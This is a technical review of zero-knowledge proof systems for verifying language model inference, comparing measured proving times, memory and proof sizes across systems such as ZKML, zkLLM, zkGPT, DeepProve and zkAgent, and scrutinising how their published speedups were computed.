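Between early 2024 and August 2025, several research groups proved single forward passes of language models and measured the resources required. Later systems are much faster, and Gailly and colleagues report about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2. But people still quote the early figures as what such proofs require, often without the details needed to interpret them.

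### Compilers for any model

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) sorts earlier provers into two groups: compilers and custom protocols. Compilers translate many kinds of model into circuits for an existing proof system, while custom protocols are designed for a particular kind of model. Two of the earliest projects on language models used compilers.

In *Trust the Process*, Ganescu and Passerat-Palmbach (2024) used EZKL, an open-source compiler for the Plonk-style proof system halo2, to prove forward passes of nanoGPT-type models with a 65-token vocabulary and a 64-token context. On a desktop processor, a proof took 5 minutes for a model with 200,000 parameters and about 16 minutes for one with a million. Memory was a bigger problem than time, because the larger model needed 173 GB and the computer had 64 GB, so much of the data had to be kept on disk. The transformers needed 58 to 85 constraints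 per parameter, while simple networks without attention needed about one. The paper presents the system as applicable to "a GPT2-size model", but GPT-2 small has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the largest models tested.

Proving time also depends on how the compiler arranges the computation. Halo2 uses a grid in which the number of rows must be a power of two, and the prover has to process empty rows too. One of the nanoGPT models took 3 minutes and 11 seconds to prove in a grid with 2¹⁸ rows, and 14 minutes and 26 seconds in a grid with 2²⁵ rows.

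*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that automatically searches for a good arrangement. The paper's example is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a grid has 2²⁰ rows, 100 of them free, and the model applies ReLU once, to a 16-bit number. A lookup table would need only one row but would add three columns to the entire grid. The compiler can instead split the number into bits using equations the grid already has. This takes 32 rows, which fit into the free space, so the grid doesn't have to grow. If the model applied ReLU 2¹⁸ times, however, splitting into bits would take 2²³ rows, and the lookup table might be the better choice.

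ZKML estimates how much computation each arrangement needs from the Fourier transforms, elliptic-curve operations and lookup tables it requires. Searching the arrangements for GPT-2 this way took about three minutes. Chen and colleagues estimate that testing every arrangement with a real proof would have taken more than 12 days. The arrangement ZKML found took 3,652 seconds to prove, compared with 5,952 seconds for a fixed grid of 40 columns.

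They proved eight models, only one of which was a language model:

| Model | Purpose | Parameters | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, distilled | Text | 81.3 million | 3,652 s | 18.7 s | 28.1 kB |
| Small Stable Diffusion model | Images from text | 19.5 million | 3,601 s | 0.093 s | 28.7 kB |
| MaskNet | Twitter recommendations | 48.1 million | 359 s | 0.022 s | 6.8 kB |
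| DLRM | Recommendations | 764,000 | 34.4 s | 0.012 s | 18.8 kB |
| MobileNet v2 | Image classification | 3.5 million | 1,226 s | 0.018 s | 17.7 kB |
| VGG-16 | Image classification | 15.2 million | 637 s | 0.010 s | 12.1 kB |
| ResNet-18 | Image classification | 281,000 | 52.9 s | 0.012 s | 15.7 kB |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 8,100 | 2.45 s | 0.007 s | 6.6 kB |

These figures are for the version with KZG commitments. A version without a trusted setup took 3,950 seconds for GPT-2.

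The GPT-2 in the table is a distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate the original. It was the largest that ZKML could prove with less than a terabyte of memory, and the proof ran on a rented server with 128 virtual processors. The input was probably only one or two tokens long, because Chen and colleagues count 188.9 million arithmetic operations for this model, and a transformer needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

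Proving time in this table doesn't consistently rise with the number of parameters or operations. The diffusion model performs about 120 times as many operations as the distilled GPT-2, yet both took an hour to prove. Verification took less than a tenth of a second for every model except GPT-2, which took 18.7 seconds. That figure is unlikely to be a misprint, since Qu and colleagues measured 12.1 seconds when they ran ZKML themselves.

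### The 90-hour figure

An often-cited estimate is that a proof for a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 90 hours. In *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, Li, Liang and Dong report that this time covered a single word of output. They attribute the figure to "a recent study", but they cite a blog post by the start-up Modulus Labs about what the company called the first on-chain language model.

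*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper from the same company, compares six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention. It is therefore unlikely to be the source of a figure for a language model, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

The figure is plausible for a general-purpose prover of that time. If ZKML's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 1.5 billion would take about 19 hours, and a less optimised system could easily take several times as long. But the figure soon stopped being a useful guide to proving time. zkLLM proved a model with 1.3 billion parameters in under four minutes. Compilers improved too. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, reports that ZKTorch takes about 44 minutes per token for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

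### zkLLM on a graphics processor

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on two families of open models from Meta, OPT and Llama 2. Each proof covered one forward pass over 2,048 tokens of ordinary web text. They used one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, along with 12 processor cores. Their results were as follows:

| Model | Committing (s) | Commitment (MB) | Proving (s) | Proof (kB) | Verifying (s) | Memory (GB) | Perplexity, original / quantised |
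|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 | 0.996 | 73.9 | 141 | 0.342 | 1.88 | 26.56 / 26.65 |
| OPT-350M | 33.1 | 1.67 | 111 | 144 | 0.593 | 2.38 | 22.59 / 22.66 |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 | 3.32 | 221 | 147 | 0.899 | 3.71 | 16.07 / 16.12 |
| OPT-2.7B | 273 | 4.58 | 352 | 152 | 1.41 | 6.60 | 14.34 / 14.37 |
| OPT-6.7B | 654 | 7.22 | 548 | 157 | 2.08 | 15.0 | 12.71 / 12.73 |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 | 10.1 | 713 | 160 | 3.71 | 22.9 | 12.06 / 12.07 |
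| Llama 2 7B | 531 | 7.97 | 620 | 183 | 2.36 | 15.5 | 7.036 / 7.049 |
| Llama 2 13B | 986 | 11.0 | 803 | 188 | 3.95 | 23.1 | 6.520 / 6.528 |

Even the smallest of these models, which South and colleagues described as similar in size to their own, has 500 times as many parameters as their nanoGPT, and the largest have about 50,000 times as many.

The time needed to commit to a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, while proving time grows much more slowly. OPT-13B has about a hundred times as many parameters as OPT-125M but took less than ten times as long to prove. Sun and colleagues say this is because the intermediate calculations differ less between the models than the weights do, and because larger tables of numbers make better use of the graphics processor. In a separate test of a single attention step, the length of the text affected proving time far more than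 the size of the model did.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Quantisation raised perplexity by less than 0.1 for every model in the table, and by about 0.01 for the two largest, so the integer versions predict text almost as well as the originals. Because perplexity is an average, these results don't show that both versions would choose the same token every time.

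A proof takes far longer than the computation it covers. A pass of Llama 2 13B over 2,048 tokens takes about 53 trillion operations, at two per parameter per token. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so even at half that speed it would finish the pass in about a third of a second. The proof took 803 seconds, over 2,000 times as long.

Haochen Sun, the lead author of zkLLM, has since ended the project. On his project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, he writes that he couldn't build the necessary software with only a few collaborators. He also considers the cryptography's computational overhead a major obstacle, one that "would require revolutionary advancements in cryptography" to overcome. That may be too pessimistic. Gailly and colleagues report that their system, which relies on the same basic techniques (sum-check and lookup arguments), is 20 to 60 times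 faster than earlier ones. Proofs still take much longer than running the model.

Sun and colleagues also claim a speedup of about 50 times over an earlier prover that they call zkML. This claim is weaker than the measurements in the table because zkML ran out of memory on models larger than GPT-2, so they estimated its times on them. They also give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, the size of its largest version, whereas Chen and colleagues had proved a distilled version with 81.3 million.

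### zkGPT and its comparison table

Qu and colleagues wanted to prove a forward pass of GPT-2 in under a minute without a graphics processor. They used a server with a 16-core Intel processor and 200 GB of memory, and the matrix sizes in their paper imply an input of 32 tokens. With one thread and without their main optimisations, the proof took 319.6 seconds. Using 32 threads cut this to 52.3 seconds, and adding the optimisations cut it to 21.8. Lookups took 12.1 of those seconds and the layer-by-layer sum-checks took 5.7. Most of the rest went to combining the resulting claims into one, and committing to the advice took less than a second.

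Quantisation raised GPT-2's perplexity only slightly, from 29.3 to 29.5 on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), from 41.3 to 41.7 on the Penn Treebank, and from 48.4 to 48.7 on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage).

They compared zkGPT with four other systems on GPT-2:

| System | Hardware | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size or data sent | Interactive |
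|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | As in their own paper | 6,096 s | Not given | 6.85 GB | Yes |
| ZKML | CPU, 32 threads | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | 7.8 kB | No |
| Lu and colleagues | CPU, 32 threads | 112.3 s | 31.4 s | 2.24 GB | Yes |
| zkLLM | A100 graphics processor | 15.8 s | 0.54 s | 126 kB | As described, but convertible |
| zkGPT | CPU, 32 threads | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 kB | No |

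In their abstract, Qu and colleagues highlight speedups of 279 times over the work of Hao and colleagues and 185 times over ZKML, but neither is a clean comparison.

*Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs for individual operations, such as those in activation functions and normalisation. Its code isn't public, so Qu and colleagues estimated the time for GPT-2 by adding up times reported in the paper, rather than running the system from start to finish. The total was 6,096 seconds, of which normalisation accounts for more than 4,000.

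Qu and colleagues did run ZKML, but their result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Chen and colleagues ran it on a distilled GPT-2 using a server with a terabyte of memory and got a 28.1 kB proof. Qu and colleagues used a server with 200 GB and got a 7.8 kB proof, so the two groups probably didn't prove the same circuit. At 28.1 kB, ZKML's proof would be about a quarter of the size of zkGPT's, rather than less than a tenth.

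The comparison with Lu and colleagues' system, from *An Efficient and Extensible Zero-Knowledge Proof Framework for Neural Networks* (2024), is more reliable. Both programs ran on a CPU with 32 threads, and several researchers worked on both systems. But the 112.3 seconds include sending 2.24 GB over a 500-megabit connection, which takes about 36 seconds. If the program didn't calculate while it was sending, the computation took about 76 seconds, and zkGPT computed about 3.5 times as fast rather than 5.

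### Why two of the systems are not SNARKs

Hao's and Lu's systems send gigabytes because they use a method called vector oblivious linear evaluation, or VOLE. For every secret value x, the prover gets a random tag m, and the verifier gets a key

k = m + Δx,

where Δ is a number that only the verifier knows. The random tag keeps the verifier from working out x.

In the same field of 101 elements, with Δ = 17, x = 5 and m = 40, the key is 40 + 17 × 5 = 125, which is 24 modulo 101. If the prover later pretends that x was 6, it needs a new tag that gives the same key. That tag is 23, because 23 + 17 × 6 = 125. But the prover can't calculate it without knowing Δ, and a guess has a one in 101 chance of being right. Real systems use a field so large that a guess is almost certain to fail.

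This method makes proofs fast because the prover needs no elliptic-curve operations for its values. But a proof convinces only the verifier who holds Δ. Anyone who knows Δ can make valid tags for false values, so a recording of the exchange can't serve as evidence for a third party. Fiat–Shamir can't remove the interaction, because it would derive Δ from a hash that anyone can recompute, and Δ has to stay secret. The data exchanged also grows with the size of the computation. These proofs are therefore neither succinct nor non-interactive, which means they aren't SNARKs. They could still serve a customer who wants to check an answer live over a fast connection.

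*DiFR* also calls zkLLM interactive. The protocol is interactive, but the verifier's random numbers don't have to stay secret, so Fiat–Shamir can replace them.

### CPU against graphics processor

zkGPT took 38 per cent longer than zkLLM in the comparison. Qu and colleagues argue that it would probably win on equal hardware, since they put their processor at 10.2 trillion operations per second and the A100 at 312 trillion, about 30 times as many. But the A100 reaches this rate only when its specialised circuits multiply matrices of 16-bit floating-point numbers. Proofs consist mostly of arithmetic on integers of about 254 bits, which can't use those circuits. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the A100's peak is below 20 trillion operations per second, so the real difference in hardware is much smaller than 30 times.

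Proving time also depends on input length. zkLLM took 15.8 seconds for GPT-2 in this comparison and 73.9 seconds for the similarly sized OPT-125M in its own paper, with a 2,048-token input. If the GPT-2 test used 32 tokens, an input 64 times as long took less than five times as long to prove. A short input evidently leaves much of the GPU idle. Per input token, zkLLM needed about 0.04 seconds on the long input, while zkGPT needed about 0.7 seconds on the short one. The comparison table therefore supports zkGPT's claim that it is practical on a CPU, but doesn't establish which protocol is more efficient.

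### One pass and a whole answer

These experiments show that a prover can handle the operations of a real transformer, and they measure the time and memory needed for one pass. With zkGPT, proving a whole 200-token answer one token at a time would take about 73 minutes and produce 20 MB of proofs. That is a low estimate, because the text gets longer with each token. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of the field that zkGPT doesn't yet deal with generating long texts. ZKML doesn't support loops of variable length, so the length of the text has to be fixed in advance.

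Multiplying measured times by the number of tokens can also exaggerate the total time. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B. The first figure multiplies the 986 seconds for the commitment by 2,000, although the prover commits to each model only once. The second multiplies the 803 seconds for a proof by 2,000, as if every token needed a new proof over 2,048 tokens of text. A transformer calculates scores at every position in a text at once, so one pass over the finished answer can in principle cover all its tokens, and later systems use this.

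Gailly and colleagues call their system DeepProve the first efficient one to verify full inference "end-to-end", meaning every token generated for a prompt. They describe zkGPT as a partial proof of concept for a single token, and say zkLLM handles only components such as softmax. Six of the ten authors work for Lagrange Labs, which develops DeepProve, so they have an interest in emphasizing the contrast.

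The zkGPT paper largely supports the first criticism. Its proof stops at the output of the last transformer block, so it omits the multiplication that turns the final row of that output into scores for GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens, and the choice of a token. The matrix used in that multiplication has about 39 million entries, compared with 85 million weights in the blocks. Proving these steps would probably take little extra work. All the matrix multiplications in the blocks took only 1.5 seconds to prove on a single thread, and finding the highest score would add about 50,000 range checks to the well over a million that the blocks already need.

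Two other gaps concern secrecy. First, the numbers in zkGPT's public input table come from the model's weights. This is harmless for GPT-2, which anyone can download, but customers of a private model would learn something about its weights from every prompt. Second, masking the sum-check messages is an optional addition to zkGPT, so the 21.8 seconds may not include it, although Sun and colleagues consider the overhead negligible.

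The charge against zkLLM seems overstated, judging by the paper. Its main innovations are for softmax and lookups, but it also describes proofs for matrix multiplication and activation functions, and it reports results for "the entire inference process" of eight models. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2 and reported a total proving time, which would make little sense if it could prove only softmax. However, they also say that zkLLM takes the input table as given, as zkGPT does. By "entire", Sun and colleagues mean all the layers of one pass, so their system doesn't meet DeepProve's definition of end-to-end either.

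Other papers use "end-to-end" differently. Chen and colleagues give "end-to-end" proving times for ZKML, each for one run of a model on a fixed-length input. Qu and colleagues object that Hao's system can't produce end-to-end proofs for language models because it proves operations separately, but by DeepProve's standard, Qu's system doesn't produce them either.

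## Measured proofs of whole answers

Because a model needs each token before it can choose the next, a provider that can prove only single passes has to make one proof for every token of an answer. For a 50-token prompt and a 200-token answer, the first proof covers 50 tokens and the last covers 249. The 200 proofs cover 29,900 token positions in total, although the finished text has only 250, so most of the work is proving the same positions again.

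Providers normally avoid this repetition by storing the intermediate results for earlier tokens and reading them back at each step. A proof of that procedure would also have to show that each value read back matches the one stored. Gailly and colleagues explain that a circuit for step-by-step generation either grows with the square of the text's length or needs a computationally heavy model of computer memory. Their system, DeepProve, avoids both problems by proving that the finished text is correct without retracing the steps that produced it.

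### One pass over the finished text

A single pass over the whole text gives, at every position, the scores that the model computed when it chose the next token. This is because the causal mask, a rule in attention, sets the influence of all later tokens to zero. For example, the row of numbers for the 60th token is the same whether the text ends there or continues for another 190 tokens.

For a prompt of three tokens, A B C, and an answer, D E F, the prover runs the model once over A B C D E. The scores in C's row must yield D, those in D's row E, and those in E's row F. F is never needed as an input, so a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens need a pass over P + G − 1 positions, as *Sable* notes. The prover supplies all the answer tokens at once, but each is checked using only the tokens before it, so the check is not circular. Given A, B and C, only the right D can pass. Given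 that D, only the right E can pass, and so on to the end.

The same property is useful without cryptography. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for networks whose participants don't trust one another, verifiers who have the weights recheck an answer in one parallel pass instead of generating it again.

The argument requires exact arithmetic. Floating-point results depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and this order can change with the size of the table, so one long pass and many short ones may give slightly different scores. An integer version of the model gives the same scores either way. Attention still takes a lot of computation in a single pass. For 249 positions, GPT-2 small calculates about 4.5 million attention scores across its layers.

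### Scales that later tokens can't change

Some ways of converting a model to integers let a later token change the values computed for earlier tokens, which the causal mask is meant to prevent. For example, a program may set the scale of its integers from the largest value found so far during the run. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) calls this dynamic quantisation. If the integers run from −127 to 127 and the largest value so far is 12.7, the scale is 0.1, and a 3.14 in the table becomes 31, which stands for 3.1. If a later token then produces a value of 25.4, the scale for the whole table rises to 0.2, and the 3.14 in the earlier row becomes 16, which stands for 3.2.

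An honest provider might then be unable to prove its answer, because the single pass no longer reproduces the scores the provider used. A dishonest one could look for later tokens that shift earlier scores in its favour. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) needed a quantisation scheme that doesn't depend on the input before it could batch the tokens into one proof.

The usual solution is to set the scales in advance, based on sample texts. Yoon and colleagues call a scheme statically compilable if its operations, constants and lookup tables are the same for every input. Fixed scales also reduce the computation needed for a proof, since the prover doesn't have to prove how it chose them. But an unusual prompt may produce a value outside the expected range. The program can then clip the value, which distorts the calculation, or abort. *Sable* instead chooses a scale separately for each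 row, so later rows don't affect the scales of earlier ones. Its integer model is still undefined on some inputs, and an honest prover has to abort on those.

zkAgent derives its scales from the weights. Wang and colleagues describe the result as unconditionally complete, meaning that an honest provider can prove its answer whatever the prompt. Weights can provide such a guarantee because transformers normalise each row before most multiplications. A normalised row of d numbers has a length of about √d, so its product with a column of weights w can't exceed √d times the length of w. Worst-case limits of this kind are much larger than typical values, so they probably require wider integers for the same precision.

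### Proving the choice of token

After the pass, the prover still has to show that each token follows from its scores. If the model always takes the highest score, the claimed token y must satisfy

z_y − z_j ≥ 0 for every token j in the vocabulary,

where z_j is the score of token j. Range checks can establish this, but ties need a rule. *Sable* picks the tied token with the lowest number, so every token before y must have a strictly lower score.

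DeepProve proves that the model chose the highest-scoring token, according to Gailly and colleagues' software repository. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a test of this step with a modified DeepProve and GPT-2. Changing one output token after the proof was complete made verification fail at the score comparison.

Most services draw tokens at random instead. Without further precautions, a provider could choose any token with a nonzero probability and claim to have drawn it by chance. *Sable*, whose prover targets models with about 30 billion parameters, gives the fullest account of how to prevent this. It turns each score into an integer weight

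p_j = round(2¹² · exp(−(z_max − z_j)/(2⁸T))),

where the scores are in units of 1/256 and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The weights add up to Z. A pseudorandom number u between 0 and 2³⁰ − 1 then determines w = ⌊uZ/2³⁰⌋, and the model must choose the token in whose interval w falls. With weights of 60, 30 and 10, for example, the first token owns the numbers from 0 to 59, the second those from 60 to 89, and the third those from 90 to 99. If w is 73, only the second token passes.

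The number u comes from a hash of the customer's random number, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the settings, so the provider can't choose it. The provider could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that produces a result it likes. *Sable* suggests that customers count the refusals for each prompt.

The end of the answer also needs a check, because a provider could save money by cutting the answer short, and every remaining token would still be correctly chosen. *Sable* therefore requires the answer to end with a stop marker or reach its maximum length. Anthropic's FlashProve, built for a much larger model, has no such rule, according to *Sable*, and doesn't cover random sampling. By default, each FlashProve proof checks one token.

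### Proofs of part of the work

Song also covers random sampling, but each proof checks only randomly chosen pieces of the computation and randomly chosen tokens. The provider commits to its sampling rule and key in advance. With the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6. Song considers 50 per cent sufficient against the usual ways of saving money, such as routing a whole request to a cheaper model, because these affect most of the computation.

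A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, using a smaller set of 153 samples. The mathematical argument that this version hides the weights is still incomplete.

*Seal, Then Sample* measures how much time partial proofs save on TinyLlama, with text limited to eight tokens. Proving all 47 pieces of the computation took 1,256 seconds, and verification took 17.7 seconds. Proving only seven pieces, two fixed and five random, took 277 seconds, and verification took 1.7 seconds. If the prover draws the five evenly from the other 45 pieces, a provider that falsifies just one of those 45 escapes detection eight times out of nine. A provider that runs a different model has little chance of escaping detection, because it gets nearly every piece wrong.

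### DeepProve on GPT-2 and Gemma 3

DeepProve's developers began with 10-token runs of GPT-2. According to Lagrange's *Engineering updates*, they later used the same hardware to prove runs of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum context length, and then moved on to Gemma 3 270M.

Gemma 3 required three operations that GPT-2 doesn't have. The first is grouped-query attention. In GPT-2, attention runs in 12 parallel heads, each of which turns a token's row into a query, a key and a value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the resulting scores determine how much of their values it takes in. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, so the prover has fewer keys and values to account for but the same number of scores.

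Unlike GPT-2's normalisation, Gemma 3's root mean square (RMS) normalisation doesn't subtract the row's mean:

xᵢ → gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d),

where gᵢ is a learned weight. The prover can handle the square root and the division with the methods described earlier.

Rotary position embeddings tell the model where each token is in the text. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers for each position at the start. Gemma 3 instead rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys inside every layer:

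(a, b) → (a cos φ − b sin φ, b cos φ + a sin φ).

The angle φ grows with the token's position, so how a query compares with a key depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The sines and cosines are the same for every prompt, so a prover can treat them as public constants, which leaves only multiplications, additions and rounding.

Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the GPT-2 rate, a proof for a 200-token text would take a little over a minute, compared with an estimated 73 minutes or more for zkGPT with one proof per token. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. It also reduces the memory each machine needs, but the provider has to pay for the additional machines.

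The single-machine figures are peak rates from the faster of two CPU machines. On the slower one, Xia and colleagues calculate 0.47 seconds per token for GPT-2 and 0.94 for Gemma 3. DeepProve's repository lists slower times, 0.89 seconds per token for GPT-2 and 2.2 for Gemma 3, for 512-token texts on a 24-core server with 504 GB of memory. Those times may come from an earlier version of the software or include more steps.

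Xia and colleagues also ran DeepProve themselves, a rare independent check of a published speed. With 24 processor threads and a 512-token input, they measured 57.1 tokens per minute for Gemma 3, close to the 64 that DeepProve's developers report for the same setting. But this rate excludes running the integer model to produce the witness, which took two-thirds of the total 1,615 seconds. With that step included, Gemma 3 took about 3.2 seconds per token, three times as long as proving alone. Better software could probably remove much of the difference, since producing the witness took at most 19 per cent of the time in their runs on a graphics processor.

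Those runs also show how little it matters whether a token comes from the prompt or the answer:

| Prompt + generated tokens | Total time | Proof size | Peak memory (CPU side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 + 0 | 509 s | 15.3 MB | 95 GB |
| 64 + 128 | 519 s | 15.3 MB | 96 GB |
| 1,024 + 0 | 1,278 s | 18.1 MB | 260 GB |
| 64 + 512 | 1,319 s | 18.1 MB | 254 GB |
| 256 + 512 | 1,465 s | 18.1 MB | 254 GB |

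Texts of 576 and 768 tokens needed about as much memory as one of 1,024, and a 192-token text needed as much as one of 256. DeepProve most likely pads each text to the next power of two. Its 512-token benchmark therefore shows it at its best, because a slightly longer text would take nearly as many resources to prove as one twice the length. Short answers to long prompts also take more work per answer token, since the prover has to process the prompt too. If a 512-token text has a 64-token answer, the work per answer token is eight times the published figure per token.

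DeepProve needed 295 to 460 seconds before the first proof for a one-off setup that includes committing to the weights. Gemma 3 did not fit on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory because of its large vocabulary table. Xia and colleagues could not get a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to run, although the repository lists Llama 2 as working. DeepProve uses the same curve as zkGPT and a variant of the KZG commitment, which needs a trusted setup.

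### zkAgent and its 767-fold speedup

zkAgent covers agents, which are language models that call other programs while they work. An agent's transcript contains text that the model didn't write, such as the contents of a web page or the output of a test. The model has to read this text, but no scores can justify it. A provider could make up a search result and then truthfully prove how the model responded to it.

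Wang and colleagues therefore require a separate proof for each tool's output and tie it to the transcript. For data from a website, they use zkTLS, which proves that a particular server sent the data over an encrypted connection. For programs that the provider runs, they use a zkVM, a virtual machine that proves it ran a program correctly. Neither proof shows that the information is true, since a weather service can send a wrong forecast over an authenticated connection.

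Proving a 512-token GPT-2 transcript reportedly took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. A later revision lowers the proving time to about 0.30 seconds per token, according to Xia and colleagues. In another test, zkAgent proved a coding assistant's run, including its tool calls, in 99.74 seconds, and verification took 0.28 seconds. If the model was GPT-2 and proving was no faster than 0.40 seconds per token, the transcript had at most about 250 tokens, which is very short for a coding session.

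The abstract gives a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT, which implies a baseline of about 307 seconds per token. Qu and colleagues reported only 21.8 seconds for zkGPT. The figures differ mainly because of the length of the text. Qu and colleagues timed one pass over what appears to be a 32-token input, whereas proving each token of a 512-token transcript separately takes hundreds of passes over much longer inputs. Scaling zkGPT's time by the number of rounding checks gives an average of about 240 seconds per token if the model generates almost the entire transcript, and about 300 seconds with a 128-token prompt.

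Hardware doesn't explain the gap. zkAgent ran on a much newer Intel server processor than zkGPT did, so rerunning zkGPT on the newer processor should have reduced the baseline.

DeepProve's repository converts the same 21.8 seconds to about 0.05 tokens per second. This assumes that zkGPT takes the same time for each token, regardless of the text's length. DeepProve's 174 tokens per minute is about 63 times this rate, which matches the upper end of the 20- to 60-fold speedup in the abstract. Both papers use zkGPT for comparison, but their baselines differ by a factor of 14.

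Dividing each proof's time by the number of positions it covers better measures the provers' speed. zkGPT took about 0.68 seconds per position, compared with 0.40 for zkAgent and 0.34 for DeepProve. The newer provers are only about twice as fast by this measure, and they ran on newer hardware. However, they work on longer texts and also prove the choice of token. Most of the 767-fold gain comes from replacing hundreds of proofs with one, which any single-pass prover could do if its scales don't depend on later tokens.

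Wang and colleagues also report that verification is 10,384 times faster than with zkGPT, for which they give a time of 4,361 seconds. That is about 8.5 seconds for each of 512 proofs, whereas Qu and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for one. Text length explains this gap less well, because the work of checking a Hyrax commitment grows only with the square root of the size of the committed data.

### Other systems and how they compare

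A University of Illinois group reported in a May 2026 talk that it had reduced the proving time for GPT-2 to 1.5 seconds per token, from 3,600 seconds three years earlier. The older figure matches ZKML's time for a single pass over a short input. If the new figure also refers to a single pass, the prover is more than ten times as fast as zkGPT. But the group's methods include batching, so the figure could instead be an average over a long text, in which case the prover takes about four times as long as DeepProve.

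In *OpenLLM* (2026), Yang, Ren and colleagues divide a model into standard operations, each with its own non-interactive proof, and combine these proofs to cover different architectures. They claim smaller proofs and faster verification than earlier work, but describe their efficiency as only competitive with that of interactive protocols, which usually have fast provers. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes a compiler that covers several tokens generated by Gemma 3 in one proof, but the company doesn't say how long a proof takes.

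| System | Model and text length | Hardware | Seconds per token | Verification | Choice of token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, paper | GPT-2 | Two CPU machines | 0.34–0.47 | 1–3.7 s | Highest score |
| DeepProve, paper | Gemma 3 270M | Two CPU machines | 0.69–0.94 | 1–3.7 s | Highest score |
| DeepProve, repository | GPT-2, 512 tokens | 24-core CPU | 0.89 | 1.3 s | Highest score |
| DeepProve, repository | Gemma 3, 512 tokens | 24-core CPU | 2.2 | 4.3 s | Highest score |
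| DeepProve, run by Xia and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 512 tokens | CPU, 24 threads | 1.05, or 3.2 with the witness | 3.8 s | Highest score |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | Server CPU | 0.40, later 0.30 | 0.42 s | Proved, rule not specified |
| Illinois group | GPT-2 | Not given | 1.5 | Not given | Not given |
| Song | Qwen3-0.6B | Graphics processor | 450 s per proof | Not given | Committed random rule, spot-checked |

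DeepProve's published speed for Gemma 3 can be compared with the independent run if both exclude the witness. For GPT-2, the closest match between different systems is the pair of 512-token results from zkAgent and DeepProve's repository, but the processors differ and the repository's figures may be out of date. Using the paper's figures instead would erase most of zkAgent's lead, so it is unclear which system is faster. The Illinois figure can't be ranked without knowing the text length, and Song's proof covers only a sample of the computation.

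## Larger models: measured parts, estimates and company figures

DeepProve's developers timed proofs of whole texts, but many published figures for larger models have a weaker basis. Some researchers measure parts of the computation and estimate the rest, and some companies publish a speed without describing their method.

### One proof per layer

Zhaohui Wang's NanoZK makes one proof for each transformer block, one for the embedding step at the start and one for the scores at the end. GPT-2 small therefore needs 14 proofs. The prover needs to keep only one block's equations in memory at a time, and after running the model it can prove all the blocks in parallel.

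Separate proofs need a link, because a provider could otherwise prove each block correctly on an unrelated input. Wang's link is a commitment to the table of numbers h₁, …, h_N that passes from one block to the next:

B = h₁G₁ + h₂G₂ + … + h_N G_N + rU.

As in Hyrax, the Gs and U are fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the random number r hides the table. The proof for block 5 shows that the block's output matches B₅, and the proof for block 6 shows that block 6's input matches the same B₅. To use different tables in the two proofs, a provider would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem. The verifier also hashes the commitments in order, which fixes their sequence. Hashing outside the proofs saves about 25,000 constraints per layer.

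For exponentials and similar functions, NanoZK looks up values at 1,024 or 2,048 points and draws straight lines between them. GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 stays at 29.41 with these substitutes. Wang measured this by running the full model without proving it, however, and the proofs themselves are for much narrower models. The following times are for a single Intel processor with 64 GB of memory, apart from the last row:

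| Width (numbers per token) | Attention | Full block |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 32 | 5.1 s | 12.3 s |
| 64 | 22.0 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 92.9 s | 94.2 s |
| 256 | 184.3 s | Out of memory |
| 768, as in GPT-2 small | 25 s (projected) | 68 s (projected) |

The projected times are shorter than some of the measured ones because they are for a graphics processor. Wang multiplies the CPU time by the square of the increase in width, then assumes that a graphics processor does the elliptic-curve operations 15 to 30 times faster. The published projections supposedly use the lower number, but this calculation doesn't give the projected 25 seconds. Tripling the width from 256 to 768 multiplies the CPU time of 184 seconds by nine, to about 1,660 seconds. Even if elliptic-curve operations made up the whole computation, a 15-fold speedup would reduce that to 111 seconds and a 30-fold speedup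 to 55.

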